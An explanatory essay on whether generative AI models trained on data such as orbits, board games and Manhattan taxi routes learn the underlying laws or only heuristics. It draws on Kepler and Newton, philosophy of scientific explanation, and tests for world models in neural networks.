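# Can generative AI find the structure behind scientific data, and how would we know? Tests for world models

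## Prediction, explanation and the question of what a model has learned

A generative model is a computer program that learns from many examples to produce more of the same kind, such as text, images or the next positions of a planet. Some of these models predict natural systems very accurately, but that does not show that they have found the law or mechanism behind the data. A common example of the difference comes from astronomy. Johannes Kepler had rules that predicted where the planets would be, and Isaac Newton later found a law from which those rules and much else followed.

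Kepler's circular orbit for Mars missed the planet's observed position by 8 arcminutes, roughly a quarter of the Moon's apparent width. According to Hobart and William Smith Colleges' *Lecture Notes*, this error led him to give up circles, which astronomers had assumed for some two thousand years. His rules instead put each planet on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. A line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so the planet speeds up as it gets closer to the Sun. The square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its mean distance from the Sun.

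Newton started from force. In modern notation, two bodies of masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r attract each other with a force F = G·m₁·m₂/r², where G is a constant. In 1684 he showed that a body under such an inverse-square pull towards a fixed centre moves in an ellipse, or in a parabola or hyperbola if it is going fast enough. The law also covers falling objects, the tides, comets and the moons of Jupiter. Ohio State University's *Lecture 10* adds the deviations in Saturn's orbit and the position of Neptune, both precise predictions that observers confirmed.

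The textbook story simplifies the history. Newton knew of seven methods for calculating planetary orbits, all about equally accurate, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, and Kepler's own rules could still misplace a planet by a quarter of the Moon's width. Astronomers around 1680 were mostly asking which method to prefer, and they could not decide on the basis of accuracy. Kepler also wanted more than prediction. He insisted that astronomy find the causes of the motions, and he proposed forces between the Sun and planets that depend on distance, as McMullin (1998) points out in *Kepler, Johannes (1571–1630)*. In the comparison with AI, "Kepler" therefore refers only to his rules, not to his search for causes.

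Newton's reasoning about gravity bears on machine learning because it shows that a good fit to data can leave the underlying law undetermined. If an orbit is exactly a Keplerian ellipse, the force is exactly inverse-square. But if an orbit is only approximately such an ellipse, and is also close to a circle, the force need not be even approximately inverse-square. The known orbits were very close to circles (Mars's is only 0.4 percent narrower than it is long), so a good fit to their shape was not enough to establish the law. Newton relied on other features of the same motions, including the fact that the planets' orbits hardly rotate in space. Any departure from the inverse square would make an orbit rotate slowly, and the rate of rotation is a sensitive measure of the exponent in the force law.

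Under the law, the rules it had come from were only approximately true, because the planets also pull on one another and so none of them moves in an exact ellipse or travels the same path twice. Newton did not offer a mechanism for gravity, and he said openly that he had not been able to find the reason for it. "Explanation" in this comparison therefore means only a compact relation among quantities such as mass, distance and force, from which many different motions follow.

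A model trained only on planetary positions might learn a very good method for continuing orbits, or it might learn something equivalent to masses and forces. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained such a model and found that it predicted orbits well but had not learned the underlying law.

### How a predictor learns

Most of these models are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In next-token prediction, engineers first turn the data into a sequence of items called tokens. A token may be a word, a move in a game or the numbered cell of a fine grid that a planet occupies in a given week. The network takes in the sequence so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that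 would have made the actual next token more probable, and repeats this process billions of times. *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* describes the procedure as a guessing game that the model plays over and over. To generate new data, a program picks a token according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again.

No step of this involves mass, force or gravity. If the network learns to represent them, it is because they improve its guesses.

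A foundation model is a network that is first given general training on a large body of data and then adapted to other tasks. One way to adapt it is fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller dataset for a new task. For instance, a model that has learned to continue orbits might be trained on a few thousand examples of the force on a planet, then used to predict the force in new cases.

The state of a system is the set of facts at a given moment that determine what can happen next. For a planet, these include its position, its velocity and the mass of the Sun. Position alone is not enough, because two planets at the same spot with different speeds will follow different paths. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) separates the state from observations, the partial view of it that reaches an observer. A list of positions is an observation, but a network could use it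 to work out the velocity from the gaps between successive positions and the strength of the Sun's pull from the bend of the path.

A world model here means a network's internal description of the states a system can be in and how they change, which the network uses to produce its outputs. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has claimed that large networks acquire one by learning to predict the next word, because text is a projection of the world that people write about. A network might instead learn a collection of heuristics, which are rules that give right answers in a limited range of cases without representing what produces them. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025) describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It had learned to treat a ruler in the picture as a sign of cancer, because the malignant lesions in its training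 photographs more often had a ruler beside them.

That network did well on photographs like the ones it had learned from. Such cases are in-distribution, meaning that they fall within the range and combinations the training data covered. All other cases are out-of-distribution, and even a small change can produce one. Mitchell also describes a system that was highly skilled at Breakout, a video game in which the player bats a ball with a paddle. Its performance collapsed when researchers moved the paddle by a few pixels, a change that a human player would hardly notice. A test drawn from the same source as the training data will miss this kind of failure. Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* gives the example of a self-driving car trained and tested in one simulated city. If the simulation makes wet roads less slippery than they are, the car learns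 to drive too fast in the rain and still passes the test, because the test has the same error.

Researchers who want more evidence than a score provides can intervene in two quite different ways. One is an activation intervention, which changes some of the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. Suppose a certain group of activations seems to encode a planet's distance from the Sun. If a researcher edits them to represent a larger distance, the predicted next position should shift as the hypothesis implies. If the prediction doesn't change, the network was probably not using those activations in that way.

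Researchers can also intervene on the system under study. Biologists remove a gene from a cell, and astronomers can add a planet to a simulation. Mitchell gives the example of a Sun with five percent more mass. Kepler's laws can't account for that change because they don't include the Sun's mass. Under Newton's law of gravitation, if the mass were added all at once and Earth's original orbit is treated as a circle, the year would shrink from 365 days to about 332. Intervening on a network's activations shows what the network uses in its computation, while intervening on the system shows how the world behaves, which can then be compared with a model's predictions.

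### Three things that go by the name "world model"

The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that "world model" has no generally accepted definition. Much of the confusion comes from three largely unrelated uses of the term.

Engineers who work on robots and games use "world model" to mean a simulator that they build on purpose. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a network on recordings from game environments until it could imitate them, trained a small controller entirely inside that imitation, and then ran the controller in the real game. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher whose company works on such systems, told a podcast that a world model lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions", as ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) reports. People have since applied the term to video generators, which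 produce images and may not explicitly represent the objects in them. World Labs, which sells software of this kind, concedes that a generated city can look flawless from above but fail when someone tries to drive through it.

People who study the internals of predictive models use "world model" to mean a representation that nobody built in. For example, a network trained only on lists of moves in a board game might learn to keep track of the board. This use is closer to the psychologist Kenneth Craik's 1943 proposal, described in Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, that an organism carries a small-scale model of reality in its head and tries out alternatives on it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, note that the networks Ha and Schmidhuber call world models do not necessarily contain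 one in this sense.

The last use is a scientific theory, an explicit statement of what a system consists of and how its parts affect one another. Newton's law of gravity is an example. People can criticise such a theory and apply it to new cases. Some proposals for AI come close to this use. *AI and World Models* (2026) describes a design by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio in which the world model is a probability distribution over theories, so the system need not commit to one.

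The subject here is how close a predictor's internal representation can come to a scientific theory. A representation can fall short of a theory. For example, a network might track the position and speed of every planet and still apply a different rule of motion in each solar system. Even a representation that did amount to Newton's law would be of limited use to physicists until somebody found a way to read it out.

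### A pendulum and a curve

A small example shows why accuracy alone cannot decide the matter. Take a pendulum with a light rod one metre long, film it many times, and always release it from 10 degrees or less. Now fit a curve to the angle θ at each time t. A cosine does nicely:

θ(t) = θ₀ · cos(2πt/T)

Here θ₀ is the release angle and T, the time of one full swing, is a number that comes straight from the film, 2.006 seconds. The physics is a different sort of object. It gives the angular acceleration at each moment, from the angle at that moment:

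d²θ/dt² = −(g/L) · sin θ

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and L the length of the rod. For small angles sin θ is almost the same as θ, and the solution is then the cosine above. At 10 degrees the true swing takes about 0.2 percent longer than the fitted one. After ten swings the curve is ahead by some four hundredths of a second, which is about one frame of film. Fresh recordings from 3, 7 or 9 degrees would give both formulas nearly perfect marks.

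If the same pendulum is released from 90 degrees, a full swing takes 2.37 seconds. The fitted curve still predicts 2.006 seconds, so within seven seconds it is half a swing ahead. Shortening the rod to 25 centimetres is an intervention on the system. For small swings, the equation then gives half the old period, about one second, but the curve still gives 2.006 because it doesn't include length as a variable. On the Moon, the metre-long pendulum would take almost five seconds per swing, and the curve would be wrong there too because it doesn't include gravity either.

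Someone could film pendulums of many lengths, from many angles, and fit a richer formula. It would pass all of these tests except the one on the Moon. The formula might then be equivalent to the true equation, or it might only be a better set of local fits that covers a wider range of cases. It would score highly on familiar cases either way. Li and colleagues give an extreme example using noughts and crosses. A program could predict every position perfectly from a stored table of move sequences, but it would be odd to say that the program had a model of the game.

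Failure on unfamiliar cases also needs careful interpretation, because even real laws hold only under certain conditions. The pendulum equation, for example, gives wrong predictions in water because it leaves out resistance.

Newton ran into this problem when he looked for the law of fluid resistance. He released pendulums from several heights, measured how much of the arc they lost, and tried to match the losses with a sum of terms, each a power of the speed. No such sum fitted, partly because the bob also set the surrounding fluid swinging. He then turned to falling weights, some dropped from the dome of St Paul's Cathedral, and got very good data and a close fit to a law in which resistance doubled in a fluid twice as dense and quadrupled for a ball twice as wide or twice as fast. But the form of the law was wrong. Newton had assumed that friction and the inertia of the fluid make separate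 contributions that can be added, and physicists understood only at the start of the twentieth century that they do not. The small misfits he attributed to experimental error were signs of this mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his result on resistance, which appears in the same book as the law of gravity, "merely a curve-fit".

### Where nobody has the answer yet

Scientists want to use predictive models on problems where, unlike with the pendulum, they can't look up the equation. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) gives as examples the properties of chemical compounds that no one has made, possible drugs, and the folding of unknown proteins. A question about a new compound is often out-of-distribution, and the model's record on known compounds is the same kind of evidence that the fitted cosine could provide.

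This is why so much of the research deals with planets, board games and other toy worlds, where the experimenter knows the true state and rules and can compare the model against them. Vafa and colleagues hope that a training method that finds the structure there will deserve more trust where the structure is unknown. That hope is reasonable, but success on orbits would not show that a similar model had understood proteins. We arguably learn more from a failure. If a model trains on millions of clean, simulated orbits and still misses a one-line law, its accuracy on messier data is a poor reason to assume that it has found the law there.

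## What counts as finding the underlying structure

We need a standard for what counts as learning the law of gravity before we can say that a model predicted orbits without learning it. Philosophers of science have debated such standards for decades, with human theories in mind, and researchers who study neural networks have since added another. These standards sometimes conflict. Kepler's rules, for example, meet some but not others.

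### The doubled star

Take a single planet that orbits a single star, with nothing else nearby. An astronomer who fits an ellipse to its positions gets

r = a(1 − e²) / (1 + e·cos φ)

where r is the planet's distance from the star, φ its angle from the point of closest approach, a half the length of the ellipse, and e a measure of how stretched the ellipse is. With the period and the equal-areas rule, this gives the planet's position on any date. Newton's law gives an acceleration instead, of size GM/r² towards the star, where M is the star's mass. If the planet starts at the right place with the right velocity, the law produces the same ellipse, traced at the same speeds. No observation of the undisturbed orbit can separate the two accounts.

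Now suppose that the star's mass doubles in an instant, while the planet keeps its position and velocity. As in Mitchell's example of a heavier Sun, the fitted ellipse stays the same because it doesn't contain M. To see what the law implies, let the old orbit be a circle of radius R, on which v² = GM/R. On any orbit under an inverse-square pull, v² = GM(2/r − 1/a). Putting 2M for M, and keeping the old speed and distance, gives

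GM/R = 2GM(2/R − 1/a), so a = 2R/3.

If the star's mass suddenly doubled, a planet on a circular orbit would fall inwards to a third of its old distance and swing back out to where it started, in about 38 percent of the old period. The Earth's year would be about 141 days. If the star instead lost half its mass, the planet would escape on a parabola. The force law can also include a second planet of mass m at a distance d, whose pull has the same form and adds an acceleration of Gm/d², but the ellipse formula has no term for it.

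The philosopher James Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, argues that an explanation has to answer "what if things had been different" questions about what it explains. The differences have to come from interventions. An intervention on one quantity may affect the outcome only through that quantity, and it must not be correlated with other causes of the outcome. If we wanted to know how a star's mass affects a planet's motion, doubling the mass by merging another star into it would break this rule, because the incoming star would also pull on the planet as it approached. The definition also distinguishes causes from quantities that only predict the outcome. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but turning its dial by hand doesn't bring one on, because low air pressure causes both the reading and the storm.

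Nobody can double a star, of course. Woodward (2000) requires only that the relationship correctly describe what would happen if somebody did.

A relationship that still holds under such changes is invariant. Almost any true statement stays true under some changes, so the kind of change matters. Woodward's example is the statement that all the coins in his pocket are dimes. It stays true when the weather changes, but it becomes false when someone adds a penny, because being in the pocket doesn't turn a penny into a dime.

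Invariance comes in degrees, and Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, use it to measure how deep an explanation goes. They compare Newton's laws with Galileo's law of free fall, h = 4.9t², where h is the height of the drop in metres and t is the time in seconds. Galileo's law holds when someone changes the height, within limits, but it fails on Mars. Newton's laws hold there too because they include the planet's mass and radius as variables, which Galileo's law treats as fixed. Kepler's rules also have limited invariance, but they still explain something because they give the right new period for a planet moved to a wider orbit round the same star. By the same measure, Newton's theory is shallower than general relativity, so a test for "the law" is a test for a law of a certain depth.

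Two of their points carry over directly to the testing of AI models. One concerns a doctored version of Galileo's law:

h + (h − h₀)(h − h₁)…(h − hₙ) = at²

The formula agrees with Galileo's at each of the heights h₀ to hₙ, where one of the brackets is zero, but it is badly wrong between them. Hitchcock and Woodward deny that it explains anything. They suggest that an explanatory relationship must hold throughout some range of values around the actual one. A researcher who tests a model on stars of one, two and three solar masses should therefore also test it at 1.1 and 2.7.

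A deeper theory can predict less accurately than a shallower one. A simple equation fitted to water, fertilizer and plant height may predict heights better than a physiological theory of growth, although the theory explains far more. So a model that had found the deeper relationship could come second on a benchmark that scores only predictions.

Chen and Zhu (2026) make a similar demand of simulators in *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators*. They argue that researchers should judge a world model by how well it supports counterfactual reasoning and planning interventions, however realistic its output looks. They think this demand is most pressing in medicine, where the question is how a tumour would respond to a different treatment.

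### Shorter than the list

Daniel Dennett proposed a much weaker standard in *Real Patterns* (1991), one that requires no interventions. He starts with a picture of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety, each row alternating between ten black dots and ten white ones. A computer has flipped some of the dots at random. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule and a list of the exceptions takes fewer, unless there are too many exceptions. On this view, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

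Kepler's ellipses easily pass the compression test. A planet's weekly positions over a century come to more than 10,000 numbers, at two per position. Kepler's description replaces them with five: the ellipse's length, stretch and orientation, the orbital period, and the planet's position on the first day. Newton's law also needs five numbers, two for the starting position, two for the starting velocity and one for GM. So compression gives no reason to prefer Newton's law for a single undisturbed orbit.

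Newton's law can compress planetary data more than fixed ellipses can, because planets disturb one another's orbits. A description based on fixed ellipses needs corrections for these disturbances, and the list of corrections grows as the record gets longer. Newton's law replaces that list with one more number per planet, its mass. Compression can therefore favour the deeper account, but only if the data are precise enough to show the disturbances.

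Neural networks pose a further difficulty because prediction and compression are nearly the same thing. A standard coding scheme takes about −log₂ p bits to encode an item that a predictor gives probability p, so any network that predicts the next token well can be used to compress its data. The test is harder to pass if the network's own size counts towards the total. Dennett similarly does not let anyone "compress" a picture by naming it F and sending the letter, because a naming system that covered every possible picture would need names as long as the pictures. When its size is counted, a network with a hundred million parameters is not a short description of one planet's motion over a century, although it might be a short description of a large enough collection of solar systems.

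Dennett also accepts that the same data can contain more than one real pattern. He imagines two gamblers who bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple rule and expects many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but does far more work. Both get rich. Dennett thinks there may be no fact about which of them has the right pattern, only a choice between ease and accuracy.

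In *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, Wallace (2024) considers two descriptions of a small sealed box of fluid. The first gives the position and velocity of each of some 10²⁴ atoms, which takes six numbers per atom. The second gives the density, pressure and temperature at each place, which change according to the equations of fluid dynamics. Physicists can derive the second description from the first, and Wallace counts the fluid as real because theories that include it explain and predict so well. On this view, a network that had learned the rules of fluids and nothing about atoms would have found real structure.

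Wallace's version requires explanatory power as well as economy, which seems right. McAllister, a philosopher of science, points out that Dennett himself named a second condition, projectability, which means that the pattern carries over to cases not yet seen. The ellipse carries over to next year's positions but not to the doubled star. So compression is decent evidence that a model has found some structure, but weak evidence of how much it has found.

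### One account for many cases

Newton's law was appealing partly because it covered a wide range of motions, and the philosopher Philip Kitcher considered such range central to explanation. In a passage that Hitchcock and Woodward quote, he writes that science advances understanding by deriving many phenomena "using the same patterns of derivation again and again", which leaves fewer facts to accept without explanation.

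Hitchcock and Woodward object that a generalization can cover more without explaining better. If we join Galileo's law of falling bodies and the law relating a gas's pressure, volume and temperature with the word "and", the combined statement covers more than either law alone, but it explains a stone's three-second fall no better than Galileo's law did. They also mention the faint microwave glow left over from the Big Bang, which has a temperature of about 3 degrees above absolute zero everywhere. This fact covers the whole universe, yet it would not hold if conditions in the very early universe had been slightly different, and it is unclear what intervening on it would mean.

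A deeper objection to Kitcher concerns how he rules out bad explanations. A man who takes birth control pills doesn't get pregnant, but the pills don't explain why. For Kitcher, the pill explanation fails because a rival explanation, that he is male, belongs to a more unified body of explanations. But if being less unified makes an explanation worthless, then Galileo's law stopped explaining anything once Newton published his, which is hard to believe.

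Still, Newton's theory is more than a list of separate laws joined by "and". GM/(2R²) gives Galileo's 4.9 for the Earth's mass and radius, and about 1.9 for those of Mars. The law thus shows that Galileo's number depends on the planet's mass and radius, and it uses the same quantity, mass, to explain both the falling stone and the orbit.

A foundation model trained on orbits, gases and proteins might predict all three well while using separate, unrelated rules for each. Its range alone would therefore be poor evidence that it had unified them. Stronger evidence would be if learning about falling bodies let it learn orbits from far fewer examples, or if the same internal quantity affected its predictions for both.

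Unification has one advantage over strictly requiring interventions: it can allow explanations that depend on something nobody can change. Physicists argue, for example, that stable planetary orbits depend on the number of dimensions of space, which nobody can intervene on, even in principle. Hitchcock and Woodward accept that this may be an explanation, though a non-causal one, because it still shows how orbits would differ if space had a different number of dimensions.

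### A state inside the network

All of these standards apply to theories and to what a model can predict. Li and colleagues ask what must be going on inside a network for it to contain a world model. Their answer takes the form of a diagram, in which letters stand for sets of possible things and arrows for functions that turn one thing into another:

```
X ──f₁──▶ Z ──f₂──▶ Y
▲         │         │
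α         g         h
│         ▼         ▼
W ──φ₁──▶ M ──φ₂──▶ A
```

Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. W is the actual living room with the robot in it. A camera, α, turns the room into an image X. The network's earlier layers, f₁, turn the image into activations Z, and its later layers, f₂, turn those into motor commands Y. In the bottom row, M is a simple floor plan marked with the robot's position, and A is the motion the commands produce.

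The diagram "commutes" if different routes between the same two letters always give the same result. On the left, someone can get the floor plan directly by measuring the room (φ₁), or can let the camera and early layers run and then read the plan off the activations (g). On the right, someone can let the rest of the network run and watch how the robot moves, or can work out the motion using only the plan read off the activations (φ₂). If the plan puts a sofa leg just ahead and φ₂ therefore gives a left turn, the real robot should turn left. When both squares commute, the network gets from the room to the robot's motion by way of the floor plan, at least in this respect. Li and colleagues expect the match to be approximate in practice, which allows for a network that relies partly on a world model and partly on heuristics.

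Both g and φ₁ must come from a class of simple functions chosen in advance. Otherwise almost anything would qualify, because g could be any function and its output could be called the model. Often g is linear, a weighted sum of activations, which makes it an ordinary probe. Where the world has no exact mathematical description, φ₁ has to be something a person can understand.

The model must also be learned, meaning that no equally simple function could compute M directly from the input. Floris Takens's theorem shows that, under mild conditions, a short run of partial observations already contains the full state of a system. If the state consists of n numbers, 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity are enough. A pendulum's state is its angle and angular speed, so five successive angles are enough. Finding a transformed copy of the state inside a network trained on such readings may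 therefore show only that the network kept information that was already in its input.

A linear probe can mislead when the quantity it finds is roughly a linear function of the input. In orbital data, for example, linear functions of two or three successive positions give good estimates of a planet's velocity and acceleration, so finding either one in a network's activations reveals little beyond what the input already contained. GM, which sets the strength of the star's pull, is a better target because computing it from positions requires multiplying an acceleration by the square of a distance, a nonlinear operation.

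Third, the model must be emergent, meaning that no simple function could read M from the output either. If a network's task is to report whether a review is favourable, we should expect its activations to track favourableness.

Finally, the network has to use the model. Its activations might contain a perfect model that the later layers ignore. Li and colleagues illustrate use with a network that Alec Radford and others trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the writer was pleased. The network wrote unfavourable text when the researchers held that neuron at zero and favourable text when they held it at one. The neuron affects the tone but does not determine the next letter, so it is a causal model of one aspect of the output.

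The definition deliberately covers only how states are represented and leaves the effects of actions for later work. It also does not require φ₂, the step from the state to the output, to match anything in nature. An orbit network that used the correct state but moved its planets by a wrong rule could therefore meet Li and colleagues' definition but fail Woodward's criterion if the star's mass doubled.

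### The same physics in another notation

Suppose that a network does have the right physics. It need not have it in Newton's form. In the eighteenth century Joseph-Louis Lagrange rewrote mechanics in terms of energies. For a body of mass m that falls straight towards a star, one writes down the kinetic energy minus the potential energy:

L = ½mv² + GMm/r

Slightly altering the body's actual path leaves the total of L over the journey unchanged, to a first approximation. This condition gives the equation d/dt(∂L/∂v) = ∂L/∂r. The left side is m·dv/dt and the right side is −GMm/r², which is Newton's equation again. In two or three dimensions, the same procedure gives the full orbits, including the new one after the star doubles.

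The Lagrangian L contains no forces. A researcher who found no representation of force in a network and concluded that it had not learned mechanics might be rejecting a network that used Lagrange's formulation. A fair test would require what the formulations of mechanics share, such as which facts determine the future and what follows from each intervention. Even Li and colleagues' definition depends on the choice of variables, because a linear g can find a planet's velocity in a network but miss the same information stored as energy and angular momentum.

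Some quantities cannot be recovered from the data, whatever notation is used. For example, the orbit of a very light planet does not depend on the planet's own mass, and it determines only the product of the gravitational constant G and the star's mass M. It would therefore be unfair to expect a model to recover the planet's mass, or G and M separately, from that orbit alone. What a learner can determine from observation without intervention also depends on its assumptions.

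Newton's and Lagrange's versions always make the same predictions, whereas the ellipse and the law agree on the data so far but diverge later. Dennett discusses Donald Davidson's comparison to 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius, which are the same temperature on two scales. The comparison fits Newton's and Lagrange's versions well, but Dennett thinks it understates the difference in cases like Jones and Brown, whose patterns sometimes lead to different bets although neither is better overall. Two networks could differ in this way too, and a single surprising prediction would not be enough to tell which had found the structure.

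### Structure that nobody understands

By Dennett's definition, a pattern can be real even if nobody has described it, so a model could contain structure that no scientist understands. Whether such a model would help anyone understand the world is a separate dispute.

*Digging deeper with deep learning?* raises the worry that a model seems to give understanding of its target only if people can understand the model, and neural networks are notoriously hard to understand. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, disagrees. Her first example is a very simple model by the economist Thomas Schelling. Two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard, and a coin moves if fewer than 30 percent of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board ends up segregated. This shows how mild individual preferences could lead to segregation, but not that real neighbourhoods became segregated that way.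 More detail about the program would not help to establish that. It took evidence about why people move, some of which arrived years later.

Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence "link uncertainty", and she thinks it is the main obstacle with neural networks too. Her example is Deep Patient, a network trained on the medical records of more than 700,000 people. When researchers tested it on 76,214 patients and 78 medical problems, including schizophrenia, it improved predictive accuracy by 15 percent. This shows that past records are enough to predict schizophrenia to some degree, but not why a patient falls ill. Sullivan attributes that gap to missing evidence that the features the network relies on are connected with the disease. She grants that understanding would be very limited if people knew only the inputs and outputs. In later work she describes opacity as largely an external problem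 of connecting the model to its target.

Henk de Regt argues in *Scientific understanding* (2015) that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can use a theory to predict how it behaves. The theory therefore has to be intelligible to the people who use it, but it doesn't have to be true, and idealised or even fictional models can serve. One sign of this ability, according to a summary of his view in Brain Inspired's *BI 225 Henk De Regt*, is making qualitative predictions without doing the calculation. For example, a physicist can tell at once that if a star's mass doubles, its planet will fall inwards, because the pull has grown and the planet's speed has not.

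Suppose a sealed network gave the right orbit for any star and any set of planets. Extensive checks against real systems could remove nearly all of Sullivan's link uncertainty. Its owners could get every answer by running it, but without a theory of their own they could not say beforehand which way a planet would go. De Regt's account implies that they don't yet understand orbits, and that seems the better description of their position. A narrower version of Sullivan's point still holds, because opening up the network would not help them unless they also had reason to believe that what they found inside corresponds to something in the sky. Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, questions Sullivan's comparison with toy models such as Schelling's and treats machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which scientists fit to observed regularities. Kepler's rules are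 a model of this kind.

Li and colleagues can test for a floor plan because people know what a floor plan is. If a network contained a structure that nobody had thought of, a researcher would not know what to train the probe to find, and would have to test how the network behaves under new conditions instead.

| Criterion | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|
| Counterfactuals and invariance (Woodward) | Predictions for altered systems, such as a heavier star or an added planet, over a continuous range of changes |
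| Compression (Dennett) | The length of the description, counting the model's own size and its errors, compared with the full list of data |
| Unification (Kitcher) | Transfer from one kind of case to another, with the same internal quantity at work in both |
| Structural representation (Li and colleagues) | A simple probe that finds the state in the activations but not in the input or output, and activation interventions that change the output as expected |
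| Link to the target (Sullivan) | Independent evidence that the features the model relies on matter in the real system |
| Intelligibility (de Regt) | Scientists' ability to use the result to anticipate new cases without running the model |

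## Checking a model's outputs against known rules

The simplest test of a predictive model uses only its outputs. A researcher picks a system with known rules, such as a board game, trains a model on sequences of moves, and counts how often the model's top-ranked next move is legal. Early studies of models trained on chess and Othello used this score as evidence that the models had learned the rules. The test makes sense in principle, because a model that allowed exactly the legal moves after every possible sequence would have the complete rules. However, a model can score almost perfectly and still have learned almost nothing about the rules.

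### A walker on a line

A walker moves along a line of five positions, numbered 1 to 5, starting at position 1. Each token is a step, L or R, and a step off either end is illegal. A "model" that ignores the sequence and flips a coin between L and R can make an illegal move only at the two ends, where a random walker spends a quarter of the time, so 87.5 percent of its moves are legal. On a line of a thousand positions, 99.95 percent are legal, although the coin flips still don't depend on where the walker is. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give a similar example with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a model that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

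The weakness comes from looking only one move ahead. After "R" the walker is at 2, and after "R R" at 3. Both positions allow L and R next, so no single move can tell them apart. The sequence "L L" does distinguish them, because it is legal from 3 but takes a walker at 2 off the line. A model that treated 2 and 3 as the same position would look fine until the walker came near an end. In the 2025 study of orbits, some of the same researchers also found signs that sequence models group states by their legal next moves.

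A system like the walker's is a deterministic finite automaton. It has a finite number of states, and a rule gives exactly one result for each state and token, either a next state or a rejection. Two sequences are equivalent if every continuation is either legal after both or illegal after both. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, shows that a finite automaton can capture the rules if and only if the number of groups of equivalent sequences is finite, and that the smallest such automaton has one state per group. For any two of its states, at least one continuation, possibly a long one, is therefore legal from one and illegal from the other, so a researcher can look for states in a model's outputs without examining the network's internals.

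### Compression and distinction

Vafa, Chen and colleagues turn the theorem into two tests. The compression test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. The distinction test uses two sequences that lead to different states, and checks whether the model correctly allows some continuations after one but not the other.

Write W(q) for the set of continuations that are legal from state q, and A(s) for the set that the model allows after sequence s. Suppose that s₁ leads to q₁ and s₂ leads to q₂. The true boundary, B_W, contains the continuations that are legal from q₁ but become illegal from q₂ at their very last move. The model's boundary, B_A, is the same thing worked out from what the model allows. Two fractions compare them:

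recall = |B_W ∩ (A(s₁) \ A(s₂))| / |B_W|

precision = |B_A ∩ (W(q₁) \ W(q₂))| / |B_A|

The bars give the number of members in a set, ∩ means "in both", and \ means "in the first but not the second". Recall is the share of the real differences that the model reproduces. Precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

For the walker, let s₁ be "R R", which leads to 3, and s₂ be "R", which leads to 2, and consider continuations of at most two moves. The true boundary contains only "L L". Suppose a model allows all four two-move continuations after "R R", but rejects both "L L" and "R R" after "R". Its recall is 1 because its boundary includes "L L". Its precision is 1/2 because its boundary also includes "R R", which is legal from 2 as well. The coin allows every continuation after any sequence, so its recall is 0.

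In the compression test, consider the sequences "R R L" and "R L R", which both end at 2. There is no true boundary between them, so recall is undefined. Precision is 1 if the model allows the same continuations after both sequences and 0 if it doesn't. The coin always scores 1 on this test, so the distinction test is needed as well.

A trained network gives every token some probability, so a test needs a threshold for which tokens count as allowed. Vafa, Chen and colleagues set it at 1 percent for each token. They also can't check every continuation, so for the compression test they sample 30 from the model after one sequence in a pair and check whether each token also has a probability above 1 percent after the other sequence. The pair fails if any token doesn't. This is strict, because 30 continuations of 40 moves each give the model 1,200 chances to fail, and a drop from 1.1 to 0.9 percent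 on one token is enough.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Their main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street connections. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and then a list of compass directions, such as N or SW. The state was the current intersection and the destination. The researchers built three datasets. For "shortest paths", they computed the shortest routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides from early 2014, which gave 2.9 million sequences. For "noisy shortest paths", they added artificial traffic and got 31 million. For "random walks", they generated 91 million wandering routes between random places.

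The models did very well on the usual measures. Between 96 and 99 percent of their routes for new pairs of places were valid, and 97 percent of the routes from the shortest-paths model were the shortest possible. Their scores on the new measures were much lower. The last two columns below give the share of valid routes when the researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one.

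| Training data | Legal next moves | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, 1% of turns forced | Valid routes, 10% of turns forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 69% | 8% |
| Noisy shortest paths | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

Keyon Vafa, the lead author, said in MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* (2024) that closing 1 percent of the streets cuts accuracy to 67 percent. The published experiment forced the taxi off its chosen route and had the model continue from there, without closing any streets. A driver with a map would find this easy. The random-walks model did far better, still producing valid routes 74 percent of the time when the researchers forced three of every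 four turns.

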